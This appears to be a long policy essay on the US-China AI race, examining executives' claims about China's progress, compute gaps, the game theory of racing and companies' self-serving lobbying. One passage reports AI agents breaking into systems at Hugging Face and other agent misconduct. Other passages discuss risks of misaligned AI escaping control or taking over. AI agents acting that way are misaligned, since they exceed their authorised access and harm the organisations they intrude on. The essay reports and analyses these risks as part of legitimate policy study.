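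The two men also disagree about how long a lead lasts. Hassabis told the podcaster Harry Stebbings that laboratories able to invent new algorithms would gain "a bigger advantage over the next few years", according to another transcript on Versolexis. He also thinks Google has the best research staff in the world. If he is right about both, Google will have more room to slow down on its own than Zuckerberg's two months would allow.

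Zuckerberg's position creates a practical problem for Hassabis, whose answer in January applied to a pause that all the big companies would join. One company that doesn't want to slow down can prevent such a pause. Transformer wrote that the executives were trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. If they meant what they said about preferring a joint slowdown, their situation was closer to an assurance game, though only among those who share that preference.

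Hassabis's July plan partly deals with this. Laboratories would at first show their models to the standards body voluntarily, and he told Axios that the heads of the other major laboratories agreed "at a high level". Once the tests had proved effective, every frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States, so Meta would have to take part. The plan leaves open whether a laboratory could refuse when the body called for a slowdown. Four weeks after Hassabis published it, Zuckerberg wrote that he opposed a "rigid process and review timeline", and that America could lose its lead if releases were delayed by even a month, about as long as Hassabis wanted for testing.

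## Is China as close, and as set on racing, as the executives say?

Zuckerberg warned that a month's delay could lose America its lead, and Amodei replied at Davos that adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. Both statements depend on facts about China that outsiders can check. Such statements combine three claims: that Chinese models are close behind American ones, that China's leaders and laboratories are racing for the same goal, and that a Chinese lead would be disastrous. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a country can stay close behind because it is good at following, without planning to get in front. A rival determined to win but ten years behind would leave American companies plenty of time to be careful.

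### The gap between models

Hassabis said in January 2026 that Chinese technology was just months behind, and Amodei wrote in September 2026 that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Outside estimates are similar or a little smaller. Analysts at Recorded Future, a security company, thought in 2025 that Chinese models probably trailed by three to six months. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* put the lag at "several months or more" in 2026, with American models clearly ahead in mathematics, coding and long tasks that a model carries out by itself. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a paper for the research institute Forethought, describes an American lead of a few months in research and development.

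Stanford University's annual AI Index, which compares test scores, found that the best American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that the American one was ahead by 2.7% in March 2026, MeriTalk reported. That lead can't be converted into months, because a few points near the top of a test can take a long time to gain. Most such comparisons also cover only publicly available models, which Hassabis thinks are three to six months behind the laboratories' best. If American companies hold back their strongest models for longer than Chinese companies do, the published scores make the gap look smaller than it is.

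In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Zimmermann (2026) wrote in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* that the model rivalled the American leaders, though he also described Moonshot as still "quickly catching up" to Anthropic and OpenAI. A few days later Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that China's advances had put American policy at a crossroads. One strong release shows the gap at one moment, and the leader can widen it again with its next model. Estimates of the gap in months have not shrunk steadily since 2025, although the July headlines suggested they had.

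The evidence that Chinese models are close is therefore strong, and neither Hassabis nor Amodei exaggerated how close. If anything, Amodei's range gives American companies a longer lead than most outside estimates do. Zuckerberg's warning is weaker, because a one-month delay would shorten a lead of several months without ending it.

*US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Washington in July that Chinese companies were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, which costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic wanted tighter export controls, so it had a reason to stress this explanation. But if it is right, Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, and Chinese developers would have less to copy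 if American companies slowed down. Executives who say that China would carry on regardless seldom allow for this. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the effect would be, and Chinese laboratories also invent their own methods.

Theft could erase the American lead. Parrack argues that the United States can't rely on its lead while China could steal a model's weights or copy the methods behind it, and that the leading laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign state.

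### The gap in computing power

The two countries are much further apart in computing power, which the industry calls compute. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026), Ben Cottier and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI study Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. From satellite photographs, they identified the cooling units on and around the buildings, estimated how much heat these could remove, and inferred that the computers in four buildings could draw 286 megawatts. Three of the buildings were running, and Cottier and Bye estimated from Huawei's sales that those three held about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

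A 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, the Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a unit. Horinger's chips therefore equal about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's compute. Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

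Comparing two sites doesn't show how the two countries compare, but national estimates are also lopsided. Parrack puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. The gap in production is wider. Somala and Bye project in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) that Huawei will make roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. Both ratios can be right because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Chinese companies have also used foreign chips. Some of those chips kept reaching them because American officials took months to close gaps in the export rules, as Lennart Heim complained in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025).

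Heim's article also helps explain how China can be so close in models and so far behind in chips. Export controls can restrict a whole industry more easily than a single training run, because one run needs only a small share of a country's chips. Consider a model that takes 500 trillion trillion calculations to train. An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion calculations a second at full speed, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, the run would take about six months using all of Horinger's chips and about 13 days using all of Colossus 2's. Both sites can produce the model, but a developer at the American site could restart the run a dozen times before the Chinese site had finished it once.

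Chinese chips may already be good enough for such work. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, fewer than half as many as Cottier and Bye count at Horinger. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether the claim is technically plausible.

The remaining American chips run experiments and serve customers, which rankings of models don't capture. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research perhaps 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The gain in speed is smaller than the advantage in compute because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. America can also serve more customers. If China has one unit of compute to America's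 nine, and each uses half a unit for research, America has 8.5 units left to run models and China has half a unit, a 17-fold difference.

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander treats compute, models and applications as separate levels of the contest. Only compute and models have been measured well, and China is close only on models. Anthropic has stressed both facts, at different times. When it argued for keeping chips from China in its May 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028, it wrote that democracies hold "a substantial lead in compute", which it called the most important ingredient for frontier models. When Amodei explains why American companies can't slow down for long, he counts the lead in months of model progress, the smaller of the two advantages. That may be the right measure if a few months could decide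 the contest. But Parrack concludes from the same facts that America has room to slow its research, because its compute would let it speed up again.

Parrack considers the objection that China could narrow the gap by pooling its chips in one national project while American companies kept theirs separate. A single American company would then have a much smaller advantage than nine to one, so it matters whether the Chinese government wants such a project.

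### Whether China is racing

Plenty of countries spend heavily on AI, so spending alone doesn't prove a race. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), uses a stricter definition, under which a country or company is racing if it makes its decisions about frontier AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputes that China is racing America to superintelligence and to lasting dominance through it. He writes that this belief is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". It is the core of the race narrative, which treats AI as a contest that one of the two countries must win. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the real race to superintelligence is among American companies. But he doesn't dismiss the danger of losing such a race. *The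 three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as accepting that a leader might at some point be able to keep its advantage indefinitely.

The companies' history mostly supports him. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all founded in response to American rivals, and Google and OpenAI each declared a "code red" over the other's models. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 was the main time a Chinese company caused similar alarm, and by then the American companies had already been rushing for years.

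But American executives who say that Chinese laboratories share their goal are right about DeepSeek and Alibaba. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told the Chinese business publication 36Kr in 2023 that his company's aim was AGI. A year later he said that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI his company's primary objective in 2025, and Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba and Meta among the established companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence.

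In January 2026, Chinese technology leaders played down their chances of reaching AGI first, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference that month that a Chinese company had less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years. He said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while the American companies could devote a great deal of theirs to the next generation. Someone who gives those odds may still hope to win, but the estimate fits poorly with the executives' description of China as a close rival.

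The Chinese government spends heavily too, and has aimed since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that the government's programme to build data centres in western China was meant to raise national capacity to 300 quintillion calculations a second in 2025. China already had 633 large data centres in 2023. These figures cover computing of every kind, though, and many of the centres do ordinary work for businesses and public services. Chinese companies spend far less than American ones. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, Brookings notes, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in a single year.

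Beijing's policy has also emphasised using AI. The AI Plus plan of August 2025 set targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A planner who believed that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the others would probably not give scarce chips to factories and shops, though a government can pursue both wide adoption and superintelligence.

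*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Rendall and his colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their best models. In 2024, by contrast, a US congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The paper adds that the US government hasn't raced consistently either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

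Public evidence can't rule out a secret programme, but one large enough to overtake the American companies would need a great many chips, and satellites can photograph the buildings, power and cooling those chips need. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data-centre hubs and found no site on the scale of Colossus 2. China could spread the work across many sites or rent computers abroad, so their finding is evidence against a crash programme but not proof.

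Chinese officials might also change their minds. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Officials who fear losing control of AI have a reason not to race for it, and may welcome an agreement that covers everyone. But the essay also weakens one reason to doubt that China was racing, which was that its officials didn't seem to take superintelligence seriously. Officials who come to believe in superintelligence may decide to prevent it or, as American executives did, to build it first.

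There is good evidence that several leading Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, but little evidence that the Chinese government is directing a race to superintelligence. Executives who say "China" without specifying whether they mean the companies or the government give both claims the same weight.

### What a Chinese lead would do

The case for alarm begins with Amodei's argument that AI which helps to build better AI could make a temporary lead a lasting one. The leader's models could then design weapons. Amadori and colleagues list possibilities that proponents of this view have raised, including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, missile defences that make its nuclear weapons useless, and coordinated swarms of drones. A government with these could disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call such a position a decisive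 strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to achieve "complete world domination".

No election or independent court could take that power away from a one-party state. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that authoritarians could use superintelligence "for world conquest, and to enforce total control internally". AI could also replace the soldiers, police and censors on whom a dictator now depends, and who sometimes refuse orders. A regime that no longer needed their loyalty might last much longer than earlier dictatorships.

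In his September 2026 essay, Amodei writes that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. He argues that projects associated with the Communist Party would risk losing control of AI, a danger he says American companies are "carefully preventing". If those projects kept control, he argues, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

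Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues. But he calls Amodei's argument an "incomplete link chain", a debater's term for a case with missing steps between the cause and the harm. China could lead in robots or factories while America led in models or cyber defence. A better benchmark score doesn't find the minerals for a drone, build it, or get it to the battlefield. A Chinese lead would matter, he argues, if it let China do something specific that America couldn't counter, such as launch cyberattacks on American weapons and infrastructure when American systems could neither detect the attacks nor repair the damage.

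The specifics he asks for could make a Chinese lead look more dangerous or less. A Chinese lead in models might be more dangerous than an American one because China is already strong in manufacturing and could build the drones. But with a ninth of America's compute, China could run far fewer copies of its better model. If the two countries' models were roughly equal, America could put several AI defenders against each Chinese attacker, on Parrack's figures. A narrow Chinese lead would reduce that protection but might not remove it.

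Amodei's remark about careful American companies is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay. He proposed slowing down partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face that summer. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misconduct by its agents, according to Parrack. Chinese laboratories may well be less careful, but the American record alone doesn't support Amodei's comparison, which needs evidence about the Chinese laboratories too.

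Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's writing. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control when he discusses safety, but assumes it will obey whichever government owns it when he discusses China. He could answer that these are two possible futures and that he fears both. He would then have to weigh the two risks against each other, because hurrying to prevent a Chinese victory makes losing control of AI more likely.

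Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make that comparison. They grant the racers' main assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, it would give its owner a decisive advantage, it matters a great deal who gets it, and others are racing or likely to. They argue that a race would still be a mistake because it raises the chance that a misaligned AI takes over, that the winner misuses its power, that a frightened rival starts a preventive war, and that a series of rapid disruptions causes society to collapse. People might also gradually hand over so much to AI systems that nobody controls them. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to deal with the others, and most of them threaten the winner too.

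The two philosophers then question whether being first would bring domination. Rendall and colleagues collect reasons others have given to doubt it. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against superintelligence, and other analysts expect spies to make any lead short-lived. An American monopoly has dangers too, because it could give an American leader the means to become a dictator.

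A Chinese lead could still be harmful. *Against racing to AGI* criticizes racing as the remedy, and a reader can accept all of it and still think that a world dominated by the Chinese Communist Party would be terrible. The argument for alarm is strong if superintelligence brings a decisive advantage and its owner can control it, but nobody has evidence that settles either condition. There is much better reason to expect lesser harms, such as more effective surveillance and cyberattacks, but preventing these would not justify the same risks as preventing permanent domination.

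Anthropic's May paper presents the next two years as decisive. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, lists this first among seven assumptions that it calls unfounded. Amodei had presented a similar pair of scenarios in January 2025, with 2026 or 2027 as the critical date. By September 2026 he was writing that AI would become geopolitically most important in the next three to five years. These were different milestones, so he hasn't necessarily abandoned a forecast. But a longer contest would make a lead of a few months less important and nine times as much compute more important.

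### How fear of a race can start one

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma and give each outcome a number for how good it is for a country. Only the order of the numbers matters to the paper's argument. Swapping the top two turns the situation into an assurance game.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 4 |
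| You race and the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| You hold back and the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever you expect the rival to do. It gives you 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. In the assurance game, the better choice depends on how likely you think the rival is to race. If that probability is *p*, holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*. With these payoffs, racing is better once *p* is greater than one third.

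Suppose officials in Washington think there is a 20% chance that China will race, and officials in Beijing think the same of America. Both hold back. Then a series of speeches and essays persuades Washington that the chance is 40%, and it starts a crash programme. Beijing had no such plan, but when it sees the American programme it raises its own estimate and starts one too. The claim that China would race was false when the speakers made it and has become true partly because of them, though each government can now cite the other's programme as proof that it was right to worry.

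An executive's warning of a race can help cause one only in an assurance game, because in a prisoner's dilemma both sides would race anyway. Rendall and colleagues write that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the narrative of a race takes hold. Beijing can already find that narrative in American statements. The Trump administration titled its 2025 plan for AI "Winning the Race", and in September 2026 Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

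Chinese readers also noticed Amodei's September essay. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a hostile article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes his argument that tighter controls could "widen America's lead significantly". Amodei wanted the wider lead partly so that American companies would have more time to be careful. In Beijing, the same policy can look like an attempt to keep China weak until America has an overwhelming advantage. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which one country takes a step to protect itself, another sees a threat, and both end up less safe. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for never discussing this dilemma, and argues that his hostility to China makes the danger he fears more likely.

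An American lead could provoke something worse than a Chinese crash programme. In a March 2025 report cited by Bauschard, analysts at FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to AGI might act before the advantage became permanent. They could move against Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, or try to disrupt the American effort directly. Amodei sees a longer lead as a way to make AI safer, but it also gives a government that believes his claims about AI's power a reason to act before the lead becomes permanent.

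Fear of losing can also lead people to accept more danger. Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials in an AI race might tolerate a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind. Aschenbrenner wanted America to win, but he too wrote that the greatest risks would come from a tight race in which both sides abandoned caution. He hoped a comfortable American lead would prevent such a race, but China would have to accept that lead without trying to close it.

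Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes finding out what China wants by offering it an agreement. His group's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far more than America's lead allows, so America would probably need an agreement with China. It recommends that America pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race whatever happens, America should resume, but as slowly as it can without losing. American companies would risk part of their lead by pausing first, but their government would learn from China's answer whether China wanted to race or had been afraid of being left behind.

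## Do the statements serve the companies that make them?

Executives are right that Chinese models are close behind American ones, but they may also say so because it helps them. Companies in every industry explain themselves to people who can reward or punish them. For more than forty years, management researchers have studied whom companies credit and blame in those explanations.

### How managers explain good and bad years

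*Attributions in the Board Room* (Bettman and Weitz, 1983) analysed 181 letters to shareholders from American companies in four industries, covering 1972, a good year for the economy, and 1974, a bad one. Managers tended to credit good results to lasting causes inside the company that they controlled, and to blame bad results on temporary outside causes that they could not control. This tendency was stronger in the bad year, and managers gave the most explanations when results were worse than expected.

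Staw, McKechnie and Puffer (1983), in *The justification of organizational performance*, compared the 1977 letters of 49 companies that had done extremely well with those of 32 that had done extremely badly. They also found managers taking credit and passing on blame, with no significant difference between the two groups. In both groups, the more a letter flattered the company, the more the company's share price rose in the following month. This suggests why a company might flatter itself, though it doesn't prove that the flattery raised the price.

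Managers may blame outside events to protect their image, but an honest manager could do the same. People plan to succeed, so when a plan fails, they look for something they hadn't planned for. Bettman and Weitz found some support for both explanations. The reasons companies gave for bad results looked more like honest reasoning, and the reasons they gave for good results looked more like image-making. *Self-Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports* (Tsang, 2002) repeated the study with 208 reports from Singapore and found the same pattern, with much stronger support for honest reasoning. Companies can also manage their image by accepting blame. *The Justification of Organizational Performance in Annual Report Narratives* (Tessarolo, Pagliarussi and da Luz, 2010) describes an earlier study in which companies with erratic results took responsibility for failures more readily than steady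 companies did, apparently to seem in control.

Later researchers used software to study far more companies. Chen (2012), in *Internal and External Attributions by Managers in Earnings Conference Calls*, used chief executives' pronouns in 50,434 calls with investors as a rough measure of how they assigned credit and blame, and found the same self-serving habit. Gong, Hao and Wang (2024), in *Are performance explanations credible or strategic?*, tried to tell which excuses in 38,889 annual reports were justified. They measured how closely each company's revenue had moved with the American economy and with its industry, and used this to estimate how much the company could be expected to blame outside conditions. They treated that amount of blame as credible and any excess as strategic.

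Both kinds of blame rose when profits fell, but the excess, or strategic, blame rose more than three times as much. The excess is a crude measure because it includes everything the model failed to predict, and the model explained only about a tenth of the variation. Even so, share prices responded more strongly to profits when managers gave credible explanations, while strategic explanations made no significant difference. When strategic blame increased, chief executives' cash pay depended less on profits. Investors seem to have discounted the strategic explanations, while boards may have accepted some of them.

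*Are Seemingly Self-Serving Attributions in Earnings Press Releases Plausible?* (Kimbrough and Wang, 2014) also found that investors neither ignored such explanations nor took them at face value. When a company blamed outside events for bad news, its share price fell less if more of its competitors had bad news too. In *Cutting Through the Spin* (2014), from the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, Kimbrough cites the doughnut company Krispy Kreme, which blamed its falling market share on the fashion for low-carbohydrate diets. He warns that the facts a company cites may be true and still have little to do with its results.

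An AI executive's claims about China can likewise be accurate without being the reason for the company's pace. Kimbrough advises checking whether others in the industry had the same trouble. AI companies pass that check easily, since nearly all of them are hurrying. But each AI company helps cause the race that the others cite, whereas a doughnut company doesn't cause a diet craze. The AI companies' agreement is good evidence that the pressure is real, but it doesn't show that any of them had no choice.

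The studies are also about profits, which shareholders always want to be higher, while speed is good news to some listeners and bad news to others. Google's leaders took credit for speed when they spoke to investors and blamed a race when the subject was safety, although the difference may just reflect a disagreement between Pichai and Hassabis.

### One premise, several requests

In early 2025 the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. One of its officials called this the "first step in securing and advancing American AI dominance" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy*). More than 8,000 people and organisations replied. Those who wrote about beating China were partly repeating the terms of the question, so what each company asked for is more revealing than what it said about China.

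OpenAI (2025) sent its proposals on 13 March. Chris Lehane, who signed them, warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". He conceded that DeepSeek's R1 model was at best on a par with several American models, but said it showed that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. He then listed four Chinese advantages. Two were China's power to direct money, energy and talent, and its influence over countries that need its loans. The other two came from democratic countries' laws on AI safety and copyright, which OpenAI did not want to be bound by.

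Lehane counted 781 AI bills before American state legislatures that year and wrote that such laws were easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. He asked for preemption, a federal law that stops states from making their own rules on the same matter. Companies that voluntarily shared information with the federal government would be exempt from state laws on the security of frontier models. His example of such a state measure was SB 1047, a California bill the governor had vetoed the previous September.

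The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is reasonable, but it supports a single national rule as much as a voluntary arrangement. A national rule could remove the inconsistency and keep the safety duties, but OpenAI asked for a version that removed the duties too.

OpenAI wanted the government to preserve AI companies' ability to train models on copyrighted works without permission, under the American doctrine of fair use. The company called this "a matter of national security" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI comment to White House Office of Science & Technology Policy*, 2025). It argued that Chinese developers probably had the same data already and were unlikely to respect other countries' copyright, so a stricter American rule would handicap only American companies. At the time, news organisations, musicians and authors were suing OpenAI for infringement (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

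The size of that handicap depends on what the data would cost. Congress already lets musicians record other people's songs for a standard fee, without negotiating with each songwriter. Under a similar licence for AI training, American companies, including OpenAI, could still use the data but would have to pay the people who made it. That would address most of the argument about China.

Google's reply largely echoed OpenAI's, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI and Google Press for Relief on Copyright, State Laws* (2025). Google asked for copyright exceptions that would let developers train on publicly available material. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes its request for "federal pre-emption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models". Google also wrote that policy would decide the outcome of a "global AI competition", and complained that the existing chip export rule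 disproportionately burdened American cloud companies, which include Google itself.

Anthropic wanted tighter chip rules. It asked the government to restrict Nvidia's H20, which American companies could still sell to China at the time, and to lower the number of advanced chips that other countries could buy without a review. It also asked for government testing of powerful models and faster approval of power supplies. It warned that without enough energy, American developers "may be forced to relocate overseas", and that authoritarian governments were already trying to attract them. This is an odd warning from a company that considers authoritarian control of AI a grave danger, because moving to such a country would be the developer's own decision.

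Meta had argued since the previous year that open models would help the United States in the global race. Clegg (2024) made the argument in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, which announced on Meta's behalf that American national security agencies could use its Llama models. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Llama for military use. In its March submission, Meta called open models "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China" and argued that export controls on them would let DeepSeek set the standard the world builds on. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes the submission and notes that Meta left out the Chinese military's use of its models.

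| Company | Premise | Remedy | Who gains directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chinese developers will use copyrighted work whatever the law says | Protect AI training as fair use | Developers facing copyright suits, including OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Google | State laws put America's lead at risk | Preemption | Large American developers |
| Google | The competition is global | Lighter chip-export rules for cloud companies | Google, which rents out computing power abroad |
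| Anthropic | China is building powerful systems of its own | Tighter chip-export rules | American developers with Chinese competitors, including Anthropic |
| Meta | Chinese open models could become the world's standard | No export controls on open weights | Meta, which gave its models away |

A government could not adopt all of these proposals. Anthropic wanted to deny China the means of building strong models, while Meta wanted to publish strong models that anyone in China could download. Anthropic also wanted more export restrictions, and Google wanted fewer. OpenAI's plan contains a similar conflict. It would bar China from American AI systems but make American open models readily available in friendly countries, where anyone could pass them on. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in May 2025 that export controls had failed and had pushed China to develop its own chips.

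The premise that China is close doesn't settle these disputes. The case for tighter chip controls also assumes that a shortage of chips limits Chinese developers more than the controls encourage Chinese chipmakers. The case for open weights also assumes that winning foreign users matters more than keeping technology from a rival. Officials most need to check these assumptions, and a general warning about China isn't evidence for them.

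Each remedy suits the company that proposed it, but that alone doesn't prove cynicism. A company being sued over copyright will have thought hard about copyright, and one that sells cloud services will know how export rules affect its customers. As with the shareholder letters, honest reasoning from limited experience can look just like self-promotion.

The premise is also older than the danger the companies now describe. Abiri notes that when Zuckerberg prepared to testify to the Senate in 2018, his talking points included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Meta had no frontier model to protect then. Seven years later, it cited competition with China again to argue against controls on open weights.

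### A count of what executives write

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) analysed 14 essays, articles and book chapters by AI leaders, published between 2017 and 2025, to see whether they share a way of arguing. He was looking for what he calls the techno-supremacy doctrine, an excessive trust in technology's power to solve social problems. He started with 19 powerful people in the industry and chose two texts by each of the seven who had written most on the subject. The seven were Altman, Amodei, Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

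He labelled sentences by whether they expressed the doctrine, contradicted it, or responded to a concern about AI. Each label counts once or twice, depending on how central he considers it, and he calculates the totals per thousand words. In his example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that call technology the driver of progress, which count double, and four that overvalue efficiency, which count once. That makes 6 + 2 = 8 points per thousand words. Responses that favour technology add 2, bringing the total in favour to 10, and other sentences give 5 points against. The text's adherence to the doctrine is the difference, 5. Its balance is the smaller total divided by the sum of both, which is one third. Balance ranges from 0 for a one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one.

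The scores varied widely. Andreessen's two texts were strongly and one-sidedly in favour, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on the Responsible Scaling Policy were the furthest against. Altman's July 2024 article on authoritarian AI was moderately in favour, and an essay he published two months later was among the most extreme. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text. In 13 of the 14 texts, the author acknowledged a risk and then justified, managed or resolved it in a way that favoured technology. The other text, a manifesto by Andreessen, acknowledged no risks.

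People with a similar stake in AI's success wrote very different things, so commercial interest doesn't produce a single message, but it may still influence each one. For example, Amodei's remarks were scored as critical of the doctrine, but they also promoted a policy that Anthropic used to distinguish itself from competitors.

The study can't show how often executives blame rivals, because Pérez-Urbina had no label for it. The nearest label, "deflection", combines shifting blame with changing the subject and attacking the critic. He suggests that competition with China helped push the later texts towards the doctrine, but he infers this from the timing. The 14 texts include nothing by Musk, Hassabis or Zuckerberg and leave out most spoken remarks, such as those at Davos. He warns that, with only two texts per author, a change between them may reflect a different audience. His scores also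 don't measure truth, so an author who refutes a concern about AI scores as more devoted to the doctrine even if the refutation is correct.

### Whether race talk weakens the rules

Abiri, a law professor, focuses more on how executives' statements affect the law than on whether executives mean them. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up oversight of AI to win. A government that fears falling behind relaxes a rule. Its rival cites this as a reason to relax one of its own, and the first government then cites the rival's change. Because both have relaxed their rules, neither gains a lasting advantage, and both are left with less safe systems.

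Most of Abiri's evidence is American. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's order on AI, calling it a threat to American leadership, and Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI rules, which supporters said was needed to beat China. Abiri finds a similar but not identical pattern in China. Xi Jinping has urged officials to seize the high ground in AI since 2018, and the final version of China's 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a licensing requirement from the draft. But the rules kept security assessments and strict content controls, and Abiri admits that he has to infer Beijing's reasons from public statements.

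He argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if three things are true:

- **The lead lasts.** He replies that the gap in performance between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country would be trading lasting protection for a brief advantage.
- **Regulation slows innovation.** He replies that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and he credits environmental standards with helping to create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD.
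- **Going faster without rules makes a country safer.** He replies that it would face more cyberattacks and disinformation at first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AI that nobody controls.

The last reply is the strongest, because these harms could reach a country whether or not it was ahead. The first reply is less convincing against Amodei, who fears that even a short lead could become permanent if AI speeds up its own development. As for the second, evidence from car emissions is little help in estimating what a particular AI law would cost. Some rules will help and others will be clumsy, so each needs its own assessment.

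Abiri also overstates how uniform the effect of race talk is. He quotes Amodei's 2023 warning to the Senate about adversaries as an argument that encourages acceleration over regulation, but in the same testimony Amodei asked for compulsory safety tests on powerful models. In June 2025 Amodei opposed the ten-year ban on state rules in *The New York Times*, while still favouring a contest with China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, despite the warnings about China. Export controls are also a form of regulation, and the race is the main argument for them. Speakers can use fear of China to argue for a rule or against one, so listeners need to check which one the speaker wants.

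### Telling a sincere claim from a convenient one

OpenAI would want protection for fair use even if China had no AI industry, because the authors and newspapers would still be suing it. So competition with China can't be its only reason. That competition could still be a good reason for Congress to grant the protection, if the facts about China and the cost of licences support doing so.

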